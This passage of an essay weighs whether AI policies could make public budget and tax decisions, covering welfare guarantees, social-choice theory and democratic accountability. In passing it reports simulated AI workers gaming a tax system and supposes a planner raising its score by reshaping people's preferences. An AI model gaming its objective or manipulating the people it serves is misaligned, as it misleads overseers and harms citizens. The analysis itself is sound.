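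A forecaster can also have a good score and still make errors that matter to the public body. Only one day before the US Senate elections of November 2026, superforecasters gave the Democratic candidate in Iowa a 52% chance and the prediction market Polymarket gave him 43%, according to Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026). If the race had one true probability given the facts available, at least one of these forecasts was off by 4.5 points or more, which is twice the error that the veto permits.

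### The case for a primary role

There is a serious case for relying mainly on such a policy, although Berdoz and Wattenhofer doubt that a society could do so. Today's overloaded parliaments can only make educated guesses, as Berdoz and Wattenhofer put it, whereas an AI system could process far more information and recalculate the whole budget when a figure changes.

Human decisions have no guarantee either. No parliament proves that its budget is within a stated distance of the best one, and the social scientists' tournament gives little reason to trust the models behind the budget. A country that demands proof only from the AI system may therefore reject a policy that is better than its current practice. If current practice is 3 below the best achievable and an unproven policy is 1 below, rejecting the policy for lack of a proof loses 2, four times the tolerance.

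A failed condition also doesn't show that a policy is bad. A model built from random samples can miss the theorem's limit by a factor of 300,000 and still support a good policy, because the system only has to rank the options correctly to choose well. If its model overestimates every option's value by 2, it still picks the best one.

The policy's objective is also explicit, unlike a minister's motives, which voters can only guess at. Anyone can read the welfare score that the planner maximises, and engineers can test the planner on thousands of hypothetical cases before a country adopts it.

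Experiments in simulated economies give some support for AI in policy design. In 2020, Stephan Zheng and colleagues at Salesforce built a small economy in which AI-controlled workers gathered materials, traded and built houses while a second AI system, the planner, set income taxes. Both the workers and the planner learned by trial and error. The resulting taxes improved the trade-off between equality and productivity by 16% over baselines that included a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, even though the workers learned to game the tax system. In 2025, Seth Karten and colleagues had language models play up to 100 workers, and their planner's taxes also produced higher welfare than Saez's formula.

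In these experiments, however, the simulator was the true world, so the researchers could sample from it in a way that a government cannot sample from a real economy. The results show that a planner can find good taxes when its model is correct, but not that anyone has a correct model of a real economy.

The comparison with human governments is the strongest argument of these, because being better than current practice is a lower standard than being close to the best possible policy. Records that cover current practice well may support a proof that the policy meets this lower standard. But supporters still have to supply that proof or run trials, because the lack of a guarantee from ministers is not evidence that the policy would do better. Nobody has done either for national decisions.

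### When the tolerance is wider than the choice

The evidence must also be precise enough to distinguish between the options, and the simulations in the climate experiment were not. Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues, who published the original results in 2024, found that the most effective interventions raised belief by 2.3% and policy support by 2.6%. None increased people's effort on the environmental task, and several reduced it. With their original prompts, Claude 3 Haiku was off by 8.4 points on that outcome and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite by 16.4. Unless these errors were nearly the same for every intervention, they would have largely determined which one a planner using the predictions chose.

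National options can be just as close. Two budgets that differ by 0.01 in yearly welfare differ by 0.1 in total, so both can meet a tolerance of 0.5, and the guarantee gives no reason to prefer either. At a tolerance of 5.6, almost any budget that a parliament seriously debates would pass, and the guarantee would exclude little except something like an immediate collapse.

### Whose welfare, and on what scale

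Even a perfect model needs a score to maximise, and people disagree about the score. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that, with at least three options, no rule for turning individual rankings into a social ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every combination of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers X to Y, society ranks X above Y.
- Society's ranking of X and Y depends only on how people rank those two.
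- No one person's preferences always decide the result.

Majority voting shows the difficulty. Suppose a third of voters rank tax cuts first, then health spending, then debt reduction. Another third rank health spending first, then debt reduction, then tax cuts. The rest rank debt reduction first, then tax cuts, then health spending. Two thirds of voters then prefer tax cuts to health spending, two thirds prefer health spending to debt reduction, and two thirds prefer debt reduction to tax cuts. Whichever option a planner picks, a majority prefers another one.

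Berdoz and Wattenhofer avoid this result by using utilities, which carry more information than rankings, and by assuming that utilities can be compared between people. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that, without such comparisons, knowing how strongly each person prefers one option to another is not enough.

An error in comparing people's utilities can use up the body's tolerance. Suppose half the population reports that a reform raises their utility by 0.1 a year, and the other half reports a loss of 0.1. Average welfare appears unchanged. But if those who lose tend to avoid the ends of the scale, their reported loss of 0.1 may equal a loss of 0.2 on the others' scale. Average welfare then falls by 0.05 a year, or 0.5 in total. More ratings of the same kind would not reveal this, because they fit both interpretations.

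Preferences also change, contrary to the theorem's assumption, and policies can change them. If residents oppose closing a road but later come to love the square that replaces it, the closure lowers welfare by their old preferences and raises it by their new ones. A planner scored on later preferences could raise its score by making people easier to satisfy, but using present preferences would commit the country to views its people may no longer hold.

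### Voting over policies

In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia avoid putting people's utilities on a common scale by treating policies as candidates in an election. They object to adding utilities because the result depends on arbitrary units. Suppose policy X is worth 8 to Ana and 5 to Ben, while policy Y is worth 6 to Ana and 8 to Ben. Y has the higher total, 14 to 13. If Ana doubles all her numbers, X wins 21 to 20, although her preferences have not changed.

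Any voting rule could combine people's rankings of the policies, but with 10^1000 policies, nobody can write a full ranking down. Alamdari and colleagues instead describe each policy by how often it visits each state-action pair. The possible frequencies form a many-sided shape, and a policy's rank for a person is the share of the shape's volume taken up by policies that person likes less.

One method from Alamdari and colleagues lets each of n people remove about 1/n of the volume of the policy space, starting with the policies they like least. The planner then picks a policy from what remains. Another method, called quantile fairness, ranks a policy for each person by the share of the volume that the person likes less, and picks the policy whose lowest rank is as high as possible. A theorem that Branko Grünbaum proved in 1960 implies that this lowest rank can always be at least about 37%,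 because every person prefers the policy at the space's centre of gravity to at least that share of the volume. Quantile fairness looked especially promising in their experiments. Some of the voting rules were computationally hard, but standard optimisation software could handle them in practice.

These methods need the model as much as adding utilities does, because the visiting frequencies depend on p. If p̂ leaves out a risk of collapse, everyone may vote for the policy that causes it. These methods also still face the problem behind Arrow's theorem. Under the Borda count, which adds up each policy's ranks across voters, the choice between two policies can depend on how people rank a third. Splitting one action into several nearly identical ones also changes the volumes and may change the winner.

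People can judge policies without a model if they can experience them first. In 2022, Raphael Koster and colleagues at DeepMind trained an AI system to design a rule for sharing the returns from an online investment game, in which players started with unequal sums. When people played under this rule and standard alternatives, a majority voted for the AI's rule. But the game was short, and people cannot live under two national tax systems before choosing between them.

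### Consent and accountability

Even if the model were perfect and everyone accepted the welfare score, people could object that nobody had asked them whether a machine should govern. A law has authority over those who opposed it partly because they had a say in choosing the legislators and can vote them out. A proof that the law is close to the best gives them no such say. Someone must also answer for a bad decision and correct it, but Berdoz and Wattenhofer note that holding a deceptive AI agent accountable remains difficult.

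Democracies already delegate important decisions. In many countries, unelected central bank officials set interest rates to meet an inflation target. This arrangement has some democratic authority because elected politicians can change the mandate and question the governor. A parliament could adopt a decision policy in the same way, with a named official responsible for it and a law that lapses unless renewed.

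This works less well for a main decision maker, because the power to end the arrangement conflicts with the guarantee. At γ = 0.9, the first four years carry 34% of the total weight, and the guarantee assumes the country follows the policy in later years too. If the policy accepts early losses for later gains and voters end it after four years, they get the losses without the gains. A law that bound future parliaments to the policy would protect the guarantee but remove voters' power to end it.

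Governments have already begun to use AI without such guarantees. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella minister for public procurement and promised tenders free of corruption. Reuters reported at the time that the government gave no details of human oversight. Rama's political promise came with no proven limit on how often the system might award a contract wrongly.

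The British government has used a forecasting company, Mantic, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. The article describes such tools as meant to estimate probabilities, not guarantee results. Such estimates can be enough for an adviser if officials can inspect its record on similar questions. Officials also need a way to use the forecasts. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, suggests that this may be the harder problem.

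### A procedure for judging a proposal

A public body that receives a proposal to use such a policy can go through five steps:

1. Define the decision, the permitted options and how long a mistake would last.
2. Estimate the most that a bad choice among those options could cost. If repeated bad choices would still stay within the tolerance, the bounds are enough.
3. Otherwise, work out the smallest tolerance that the data support and compare it with the differences between the options.
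4. Check whether the people affected accept the welfare score, can appeal against a decision and can end the arrangement.
5. Give the policy the largest role whose requirements it meets, with a fallback in case it fails.

An easy case is a tax office that sends 100,000 reminders a year to people who pay late, and wants a policy to choose between two versions of the letter. A wrong choice lasts only until the next mailing, so errors do not build up over a long horizon. The office sends each version to 20,000 people at random. With 95% confidence, this trial measures the difference in payment rates to within about one percentage point, so the version that did better in the trial is at most about one point worse than the other.

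The office can test for harm at the same time. If none of the 20,000 people who received a version suffers a serious harm that the office defined beforehand, the rule of three puts the risk below about 1 in 6,700. The office can notice if people's responses change by continuing to send both versions to small random groups. The policy can act as a delegate here because Parliament has already decided what people owe, recipients can appeal to an official, and the office can change the letter at the next mailing.

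National taxation is a hard case because the country makes one main decision a year, each decision's effects last for decades, and people change their behaviour in response. Suppose the serious proposals differ by up to 0.02 in yearly welfare, or 0.2 in total. Choosing between them requires a tolerance below 0.2. The simulation lemma then requires the model's total variation error to be at most about 0.0011 in every state-action pair, roughly a fortieth of the regressions' error in the climate experiment. Even with sampling access, the more favourable formula by Agarwal and colleagues gives 25,000 samples per pair, before constants and logarithms.

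The proposal also fails the fourth step. When voters argue over taxes, much of their disagreement is about how much weight the worst-off should get. A planner can't start without that weight, the q in the welfare function, so whoever sets it decides much of the argument beforehand.

The policy could still take on smaller parts of the work. As an adviser, it could forecast how much revenue each proposal would raise and who would pay, with a range for each figure and a public record of its past errors. It could also have the power to veto budgets that break a debt limit. Parliament could let it adjust tax thresholds each year by a percentage within one point of inflation, if even the worst sequence of adjustments can be shown to do little damage. Parliament would continue to decide how to divide the tax burden.
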